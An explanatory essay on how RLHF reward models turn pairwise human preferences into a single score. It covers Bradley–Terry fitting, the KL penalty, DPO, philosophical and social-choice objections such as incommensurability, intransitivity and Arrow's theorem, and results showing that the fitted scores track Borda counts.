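# Learning one score for "better" from pairwise human preferences: why it roughly works and why that is surprising

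## How comparisons are turned into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers collect many such judgements, fit a model that gives every output a single number, called its score, and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. Researchers call the fitted model a reward model (older papers also say preference model). For a chatbot, this one score has to cover accuracy, style, taste and morals for people who disagree about them. The score predicts people's choices well enough to be useful, although nothing in the method guarantees that it will.

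### From a pair of outputs to a trained system

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI used the method to train a language model, a network that continues text, to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. The team first fine-tuned the model on summaries written by the posters themselves. They then hired people, called labelers, to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. Some of these summaries came from models and some from the posters. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 of them.

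The rest of the procedure needs no labelers. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons so that it tended to score the summaries people had picked higher than the ones they had rejected. Then the summarizer wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Researchers call a system trained this way a policy, because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Developers can then collect comparisons of the updated policy's outputs and repeat the process.

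The policy does not train on the raw score. For an output y to a prompt x, its reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r(x, y) is the score, π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives to y, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting policy gave it, and β is a positive constant chosen by the developers. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as before to write a certain summary. The penalty on that summary is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of score. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because far from that text people's approval can fall while the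 score keeps rising.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the same steps from one task to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's interface, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. To save reading time, each ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The contractors' instructions affect what the score can mean, because they settle some of the trade-offs between qualities before anyone fits a model to the comparisons. When a request was potentially harmful, so that helping the user conflicted with avoiding harm, the training comparisons put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, the team told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

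### Why labelers compare outputs instead of rating them

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could have asked for a mark for each clip and trained a model to predict it, but people found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same problem when they asked for numerical ratings of text. To give an output 7 out of 10, a labeler needs a standard for 7, has to apply it consistently over hundreds of outputs, and has to share it with the other labelers. In a comparison, each output serves as the standard for the other, so a strict labeler and a generous one can give the same answer.

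Both teams report this difficulty from experience and give no figures for it. In a separate test with a simulated labeler, Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the true numerical totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. So learning from comparisons can lose little even relative to perfectly accurate scores, which no human labeler supplies.

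One drawback of comparisons is that each carries very little information, at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits comparisons with less bias and inconsistency than ratings, but warns that a model fitted to labels with so little information can credit the wrong feature of the output. If the longer answer was also the correct one in most pairs, the labels alone would not show whether people liked its length or its correctness.

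Comparisons are also convenient, because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written either. They also fit into existing statistical models of choice, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason they remain common. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says that some labelers mark how much better one output is on a scale of up to eight points, but almost everyone reduces this rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

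### The formula

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two outputs, r is the scoring function, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The logistic function σ turns any difference between the two scores into the probability that A is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

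Say a reward model gives three answers to the same question, A, B and C, the scores 2.0, 0.6 and 0. The formula then yields these predictions:

| Pair | Difference in score | Chance that a labeler picks the first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.4 | 80% | 4.06 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 65% | 1.82 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 88% | 7.39 |

The odds are the chance of picking the first answer divided by the chance of picking the second, and they equal e raised to the difference in score. Because the differences add up (1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0), the odds multiply (4.06 × 1.82 = 7.39). Checking whether the odds multiply this way tests the claim that all three answers lie on one scale. If people picked A over B 80% of the time and B over C 65% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, no three scores would reproduce the results. The constraint is tighter with more answers. Ten answers to one prompt form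 45 pairs, and nine score differences must account for all 45 probabilities.

One derivation of the logistic curve assumes that each output has a fixed worth plus a random disturbance that varies from one judgement to the next, and that the labeler picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice probabilities follow this curve exactly, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. Economists call the same formula the binary logit and use it to model choices between products or routes to work. When the comparisons come from people with different preferences, the fitted score also depends on whose judgements were included and how often, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats as a problem of social choice.

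None of this shows that human judgement has the logistic form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that researchers use the model because it gives a simple training objective, and that it leaves out much of what makes preferences vary. Christiano and colleagues had already modified the model by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. In the original formula, the chance that the labeler picks the lower-scored option shrinks toward zero as the score difference grows.

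### Fitting the scores

Fitting means finding the function r under which the labelers' actual choices are as probable as possible. In practice developers minimize a loss:

Loss(r) = − average over D of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

D is the dataset of comparisons, w is the output that the labeler chose for prompt x, l is the rejected output, and log is the natural logarithm. With the scores above, the loss is 0.22 if the labeler picks A over B and 1.62 if the labeler picks B over A. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen outputs and lowering those of rejected ones. The size of each push equals one minus the probability that the model had given to the actual choice, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The push is larger for pairs that the model has in the wrong order than for pairs with similar scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*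 (2026) describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores.

The observed choices are yes or no, while the fitted differences are quantities. If a thousand people judged the pair A and B and 800 chose A, the difference of 1.4 could be calculated directly from the count. Real datasets have far fewer judgments per pair. Ziegler and colleagues had several labelers answer only 5% of their queries, so most queries got a single answer. The reward model can estimate a difference only by treating many different pairs as alike, for instance by learning that labelers usually but not always favour the politer of two correct answers. Its scores are therefore generalizations, even for outputs in its training data.

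### The missing zero

Adding 10 to every score in the example gives A, B and C scores of 12.0, 10.6 and 10, but the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant for each prompt, written f(x), does not change any preference between two outputs for the same prompt. A poem and a piece of tax advice that both score 3 need not be equally good in any sense. A high score also does not mean that an output is good, since the best of three bad answers still gets the highest score of the three.

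Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the posters' summaries. The logistic curve fixes the unit, because a one-point difference in score always means odds of 2.72 to 1. Doubling every score in the example therefore raises the predicted chance of A over B from 80% to 94%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward scale-free, but that is true only of its zero, not its unit.

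The choice of zero doesn't affect the last step of training either. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the policy that earns the highest possible reward after the KL penalty. It multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one, which cancels any constant added to the rewards. Differences between rewards, however, have a large effect. In the example, the probability of answer A relative to answer C rises by a factor of 7.39 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.5. Training depends on how much better the reward model rates one output than another, although the labelers may only have said which one they preferred.

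### The network behind the number

A reward model is usually a converted language model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer turns that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the next token. Developers replace this layer with one that has a single output, the score. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues converted, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the conversion replaced 50,257 outputs with one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers usually take the score at the final token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

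The new layer only multiplies each entry of the list by a weight and adds up the results. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They note that if everything below the new layer stayed fixed, fitting the reward model would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two such lists. In practice, developers train the whole network on the comparisons. Much of the reward model's ability still seems to come from pretraining, since Ziegler and colleagues got good results on two writing-style tasks from only 5,000 human choices. A network without pretraining would have had to learn English from those choices as well.

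The reward model can be much smaller than the policy it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An output's implied score is β times the logarithm of a ratio: the policy's probability of producing that output after training divided by its probability before. The method still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and so still assumes that one number per output accounts for people's choices, as Raheja and Pochhi also observe.

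People sometimes describe RLHF as learning "a single value function" from human preferences, meaning the score. In reinforcement learning, "value function" has an older meaning, which is the total reward a policy is expected to collect from its present situation onward. Summarizer training involves both. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scores a finished summary. Their value function, a separate network that PPO needs, takes a half-written summary and estimates the reward the policy will end up with if it continues writing as it usually does. The value function has to change whenever the policy improves, while the score of a given summary stays the same until someone refits the reward model. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the team started the value function as a copy of the reward model.

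### Origins

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to derive a scale from comparisons. He assumed that each of two things makes an impression that varies around a fixed value, following a normal distribution, and that people choose whichever impression is stronger at the moment. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. The Elo rating in chess is a close relative, in which the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed in 2011 that reinforcement learning use preferences instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017 and taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language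 models, using the pretrained network, single-output layer and KL penalty that the later summarization and InstructGPT projects kept. The name RLHF came into use only after that.

### What developers use comparisons for in 2026

Comparisons are now one training signal among several. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests, developers can use the check as the reward. Lambert assigns preferences to questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. The labels don't have to come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources alongside ordinary annotators, and the score is fitted the same way for all of them.

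Written rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer, are a third kind of signal, and some are derived from comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a model to draft five candidate rubrics for each labeled pair, then checks whether each rubric reproduces the pair's existing label. Rubrics that fail are revised or discarded, and an AI judge applies the remaining ones during training. Besides scalar reward models, there are also generative ones, which write out an assessment before they judge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two kinds for efficiency.

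People also use comparisons to test finished systems. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of opening its testing service to businesses. It is harder to establish how much the large developers still rely on human comparisons in training. Lambert describes collecting preference data as the most opaque part of the whole process, and the contracts under which developers buy such data often forbid them to release it.

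## Why one score was not to be expected

The fitting procedure would give every output a number even if the labelers had tossed coins, so the existence of a score is not evidence that people judge by a single standard. Philosophers, psychologists and economists had reasons to think that they don't, and most of these reasons predate RLHF by decades. A later argument in AI safety was that even if people did share a standard, a few thousand judgements would be far too few to convey it.

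### Values with no common scale

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate ends and that pursuing some of them means sacrificing others. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with generosity. He thought that grading all values on one scale would turn moral decision into an operation "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

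Two values can conflict and still be measured on one scale. A tenant who has to choose between low rent and a quiet street may know exactly how much extra rent the quiet is worth. The stronger claim is that some options are incommensurable. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this to mean that neither option is better than the other and that they are not equally good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

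The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, presents it with a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the career in philosophy.
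4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. No scores can satisfy all three premises. If law and philosophy both score 50, the extra $1,000 raises law's score above 50 and makes it the better career, which contradicts premise 3. If their scores differ, one career is already better without the extra money, which contradicts premise 1.

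Chang uses an example to answer the objection that one of the careers really is better and people just can't tell which. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to them than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. They don't seem to be missing any fact about their own taste.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Raz held that the options cannot be compared. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation that she calls being on a par. If the options are incomparable or on a par, no set of scores represents them correctly. If "better" is vague, many rankings are equally acceptable. There is one correct ranking for a reward model to find only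 if people are merely ignorant of which option is better.

None of this stops people from choosing, and a reward model can be trained on choices alone. A labeling form can force a choice, as with the eight-point scale that Lambert mentions, which has no midpoint, so every answer favours one side. Options can also be comparable when the values behind them are not. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post that applies Chang's work, gives the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing is still better for humanity than answering. The post therefore recommends asking labelers one overall question instead of fitting a separate score for each value and combining the scores.

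Under this reply, a label need not reflect any scale. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that when people must pick one of two options, their answers look complete even if their preferences are not. A labeler can also choose sensibly without ranking the options. The economist Amartya Sen developed a theory of choice in which it is enough to pick an option that is not worse than any other.

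In an invented example, labelers compare two letters of condolence, a candid one (A) and a gentle one (B). They find neither better, so their forced choices split evenly. Correcting a spelling mistake in A gives A+. Nine in ten labelers prefer A+ to A, but they still split evenly between A+ and B. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A.

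| Pair | Labelers' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

All three predictions are wrong, but counting correct guesses would not show this, because the scores pick the favourite in the one pair that has one, and no method can beat 50% on an even split. A dataset could therefore be full of incommensurable pairs without lowering the reward model's accuracy relative to other methods. Training would still treat B as 0.58 points better than A, although the labelers never reported that B was better.

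### What a numerical scale requires

Numbers can represent a person's ranking only if the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that for a relation of preference or indifference, transitivity is enough when the options are finite in number or countable (can be put in a list). For larger sets, such numbers can still fail to exist, and the usual remedy is to require continuity as well. Roughly, this means that if one option is better than another, options close enough to the first are also better than the second.

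Lexicographic preferences violate that condition. A labeler has such preferences if, for example, they always prefer the more honest answer and use style only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously from 0 to 1, then at each level of honesty there must be a gap between the scores of the least and most stylish answers. The gaps for two different levels cannot overlap, because every answer at the higher level beats every answer at the lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each level of honesty needs its own fraction. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

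This result does not apply to written answers, because they are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list them all. If honesty and style each run from 0 to 10 in whole points, the score 11 × honesty + style reproduces the labeler's ranking exactly.

The difficulty returns in training, because a policy produces outputs at random and training raises their average score. Suppose one policy always gives answers with honesty 10 and style 0, which score 110. Another always gives answers with style 10, but 5% of them have honesty 9 instead of 10. Its average score is 119.45, so training favours it, even though the labeler would not give up any honesty for any amount of style.

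Comparing averages in this way amounts to ranking gambles, which requires the stronger conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1947. Besides completeness and transitivity, they require a continuity condition for gambles, which this labeler violates, and independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which is better. Lambert says that RLHF relies on their theorem but that essentially none of its conditions hold for labelers, whose preferences drift during the work and depend on how someone frames the question. This criticism applies to maximizing the average score, but not fully to fitting a ranking to comparisons, which requires weaker conditions.

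#### Tversky's experiment

Transitivity can fail for ordinary reasons. Tversky imagined an employer who picks the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their test scores are within three points, in which case he picks the more experienced one. If each applicant in a series scores slightly higher and has slightly less experience than the one before, the employer prefers each applicant to the next. But he prefers the last to the first if their scores differ by more than three points.

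To see whether people choose this way, Tversky offered students five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, which gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize in figures but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test. Tversky kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between the extremes, and showed each one every pair 20 times over five weeks.

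Six of the eight made majority choices that formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so the first four figures imply that the student should pick a over e more than 99% of the time. Another participant described the employer's rule almost exactly when he explained his choices afterwards. Tversky asked him whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, and he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

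Later researchers have disputed how much this shows. Five students had statistically significant violations by Tversky's test. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution and found significant violations for only one student.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reject Tversky's criterion. In their example, a student offers a professor two of three meeting places, and the professor picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many meetings she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although her ranking on any given day is consistent. They therefore tested a different hypothesis, under which rankings can change from moment to moment but are never cyclic. It allows the professor's pattern, but overall it is more restrictive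 than Tversky's criterion. Of 107 data sets that combined many people's choices, only four violated it significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, defend Tversky's criterion and his finding. They modelled how people weigh a difference in prize against a difference in the chance of winning, and fitted the model to his lottery data and six replications. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them had cyclic majority choices of the kind it predicted.

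This dispute is mainly about whether people are irrational, but a single score is hard to fit to their choices whether or not they are. The professor is rational, yet no three fixed numbers reproduce her choices. A model could predict her choices only if its input included the day, and a reward model's input usually lacks the equivalent information about its labelers.

A better defence of the score is that cycles in one person's preferences seem to require deliberate setup. Tversky cites at least seven earlier preference experiments that had found no significant violations of transitivity. He selected his participants and designed his gambles to produce cycles, and fewer students showed them when he changed the gambles. When he gave three versions to 36 other students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the differences in the chance of winning, and 8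 when he narrowed the differences in prize.

The defence doesn't rule out one worrying case, in which labelers overlook small losses of accuracy and reward small gains in polish. They could then prefer each training round's answers to the previous round's, even though the last answers are worse by their own standards than the first.

### Consistent people, cyclic groups

Even if every labeler had a complete and transitive ranking, the group might not. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in 1785. Say three labelers rank three answers to a question about a medical symptom:

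| Labeler | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Thorough | Kind |
| Ben | Thorough | Kind | Brief |
| Chloe | Kind | Brief | Thorough |

Ana and Chloe prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, Ana and Ben prefer the thorough answer to the kind one, and Ben and Chloe prefer the kind answer to the brief one. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. As Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the brief answer would need a higher score than the thorough one, the thorough one a higher score than the kind one, and the kind one a higher score than the brief one, which is impossible. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, whereas predicting the majority's choice for each pair would be right two-thirds of the time.

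Xiao and colleagues cite a calculation that with only three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Any such calculation depends on assumptions about how rankings vary between people, and people with similar tastes produce fewer cycles than people who rank at random. A cycle in a long list may also do little harm. If the tenth, eleventh and twelfth best answers form a cycle, there can still be a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

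In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. Consider any rule that accepts every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options, and turns each combination into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no such rule can meet all of these requirements:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
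- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Critics often cite the theorem as a limit on RLHF. *The Nature of Preferences*, publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, concludes from such results that no way of combining preferences can satisfy all fairness criteria at once. This is true of Arrow's criteria, and it applies to reward models. The fitted difference between A and B can change when labelers compare each with a third answer, which violates the second requirement.

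But the theorem doesn't rule out a group score. The Borda count, which ranks options by their average support against the others, always yields one, though it violates that same requirement. The theorem also applies only to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and actual preferences may be more orderly. If each labeler has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction, majority preferences among an odd number of labelers cannot form a cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s. Arrow's theorem also doesn't limit how well a score predicts choices, since its requirements concern fairness.

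Xiao and colleagues offer a reply specific to RLHF. Datasets usually contain one label per pair, so one answer wins each recorded comparison outright. They prove that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. This guarantee is narrow because the "majority" for each pair is a single labeler, so the Condorcet winner is the answer that won all its recorded comparisons. Assigning labelers to pairs differently could have produced a different winner, or none. In the example above, the brief answer would win if Ana judged all three pairs, and the thorough one would win if Ben did.

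### Too much to specify, too few comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a series of essays that human values are too intricate to write down. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) he imagined a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user asks it to get their mother far away from a burning building, and it blows up the building and throws her body clear. Every correction to the wish leaves out something else the user cares about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he added that leaving out one value can ruin the result. An optimizer with every human value except a dislike of boredom might create a future that consists of one excellent experience repeated forever.

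Applied to a reward model, the argument has these steps:

1. What people value has many parts, and no short formula generates them.
2. Leaving out a single part can make the result worthless once a system optimizes hard for the rest.
3. A modest set of comparisons cannot specify so many parts.
4. So a score learned from such a set will leave out something essential.

Premise 3 looks strong because preference datasets contain far less information than anyone would expect to need to write down human values. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information about what people preferred, so the 64,832 comparisons in the summarization dataset contain at most about 8 kilobytes, or three pages of plain text. Reward models for general chatbots have used tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which by the same calculation amount to a short book at most.

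The usual reply is that a pretrained language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about subjects such as kindness, fraud and good prose, so three pages may be enough to indicate which of its existing concepts matter. Since large language models became capable, people have disputed whether this weakens Yudkowsky's argument.

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), compared human values to human faces. Faces are also intricate, and nobody can specify one by hand, but image generators learn to draw them from examples with only slight errors. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that drawing a typical face is the wrong test, because an optimizing system searches for the image with the highest score. The image that a network rates as most face-like may not resemble a face at all.

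Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people when the outcomes were described in words. He accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, but argued that developers now had something close to a usable function for judging outcomes, which they could consult and build on well before AI became dangerous. He read MIRI's earlier writing as predicting that this would be hard.

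Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had misread him. He said his argument had always been about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictive model of the world. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made the same distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

Both sides accept that language models can report ordinary human judgements, but they disagree about how much that helps when a system has to act on those judgements and optimize for them. RLHF is relevant because it tries to use what a network has learned about people's judgements to shape how a system behaves. Its success counts against the claim that a few pages' worth of labels can't convey anything useful about values. It is weaker evidence about the second premise, because the KL penalty limits the search for high scores. *The Nature of Preferences*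 claims more modestly that, in practice, RLHF deals with tractable problems of style and performance and doesn't try to capture human values in full.

### Five candidate explanations

At least five explanations of why a single score works in spite of these arguments are possible, and more than one could be true.

1. People share an evaluative scale. Under their disagreements, they weigh qualities such as accuracy, clarity and kindness in much the same way, and the score approximates these common weights.
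2. Pooling cancels individual differences. Each labeler has peculiar tastes, but the tastes pull in different directions, so a model fitted to everyone's choices keeps mainly what they have in common, even if that is only a small part of each person's judgement.
3. Most compared pairs differ in plain competence. One answer gets the facts wrong or ignores the request, and people with very different values would all reject it.
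4. Pretraining already supplies the relevant concepts. The network can recognize a rude or evasive answer before it sees any comparisons, which only have to determine how much each such quality counts.
5. Training stays close to the starting policy, where one direction of improvement is enough. A walker who takes a few steps on a hillside needs to know only which way is up, even if the landscape has many peaks and no single direction leads to all of them.

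## What the mathematics says a single score recovers

For any population of labelers, we can calculate which scores the fitting procedure will return. This shows what labelers would have to be like for a single score to serve them well, but not whether real labelers are like that.

### When everyone shares one scale

In the simplest case, all labelers choose according to the same Bradley–Terry scores. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe such labelers by assigning the outputs shares that add up to 100%. The chance of picking A over B is A's share divided by the sum of A's and B's shares. They prove that if every pair has some chance of being compared, an output's best-fitting score is the logarithm of its share plus a constant. The scores 2.0, 0.6 and 0 in the earlier example correspond to shares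 of 72%, 18% and 10%. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network closely recovered the labeler's shares.

A single score loses nothing when all the choices are based on one scale. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that the same procedure could have trouble when labelers hold diverse viewpoints, because its assumption about how they choose is then false.

### When labelers differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the procedure returns in that case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the labeler's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and which of two instructions the labeler was following.

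Their main theorem is that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, which is the average probability that a labeler prefers an output to each of the others. The theorem concerns a finite set of outputs for one prompt. It assumes that every pair is compared equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the model can give each output any score. If an output wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so there may be no best-fitting scores. The theorem therefore allows a small penalty on large scores.

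The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in A's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each output A,

Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ P(A over C)

where both sums run over all the other outputs C. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if it meets each other output once, and the right side is the number it gets on average. Now add ½ to both sides, as if A also tied with itself. The left side becomes G(r(A)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(C)) over all the outputs. G is the same function for every output, and it increases with t. So the output with more actual wins, and therefore the higher Borda count, must have the higher score. The penalty on large scores adds another increasing term, which leaves the argument intact.

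Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A is the Condorcet winner, since 60% prefer it to each of the others. But B beats A 40% of the time and beats C every time, so its Borda count is 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer's tie with itself, which changes the figures to 0.63, 0.57 and 0.30 but not their order.) The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

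| Pair | Labelers' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each answer. A's predicted chances of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its actual 60% and 60%. The score still ranks B above A, even though the majority prefers A.

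Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers want. B is the better compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of labelers rank A last. The result's dependence on C, an answer that nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If labelers compared only A and B, A would score higher. If developers draw both answers in each pair independently from some distribution, wins against common answers count for more than wins against rare ones. In this example, B gets the top score only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. Developers could therefore change which answer scores highest by adding or removing poor answers, without any labeler changing their mind.

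### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 80% of labelers value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other 20% value A at 10 and B at 0. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, B wins 80% of comparisons, and its score is higher than A's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But the average value across labelers is 2.0 for A and only 0.8 for B.

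Siththaranjan and colleagues give a realistic version of this case. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less often. This helps most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the money.

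Strong minority preferences are one source of this problem, but it can also arise when, for every pair, most choices favour the option with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option a is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option b is worth 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and option c is worth 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, but the score ranks b first because b has the highest Borda count, helped by the 90% of people who prefer it to c.

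No algorithm could recover averages from choices of this kind. In another of their examples, everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In a second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half of each population picks B, so the comparisons look the same, even though B is better on average in the first population and A is better in the second. Numerical ratings would distinguish the two populations, because a model fitted to ratings by least squares converges on the average. But labelers would have to use the numbers consistently, and the difficulty of getting them to do so is why developers turned to comparisons.

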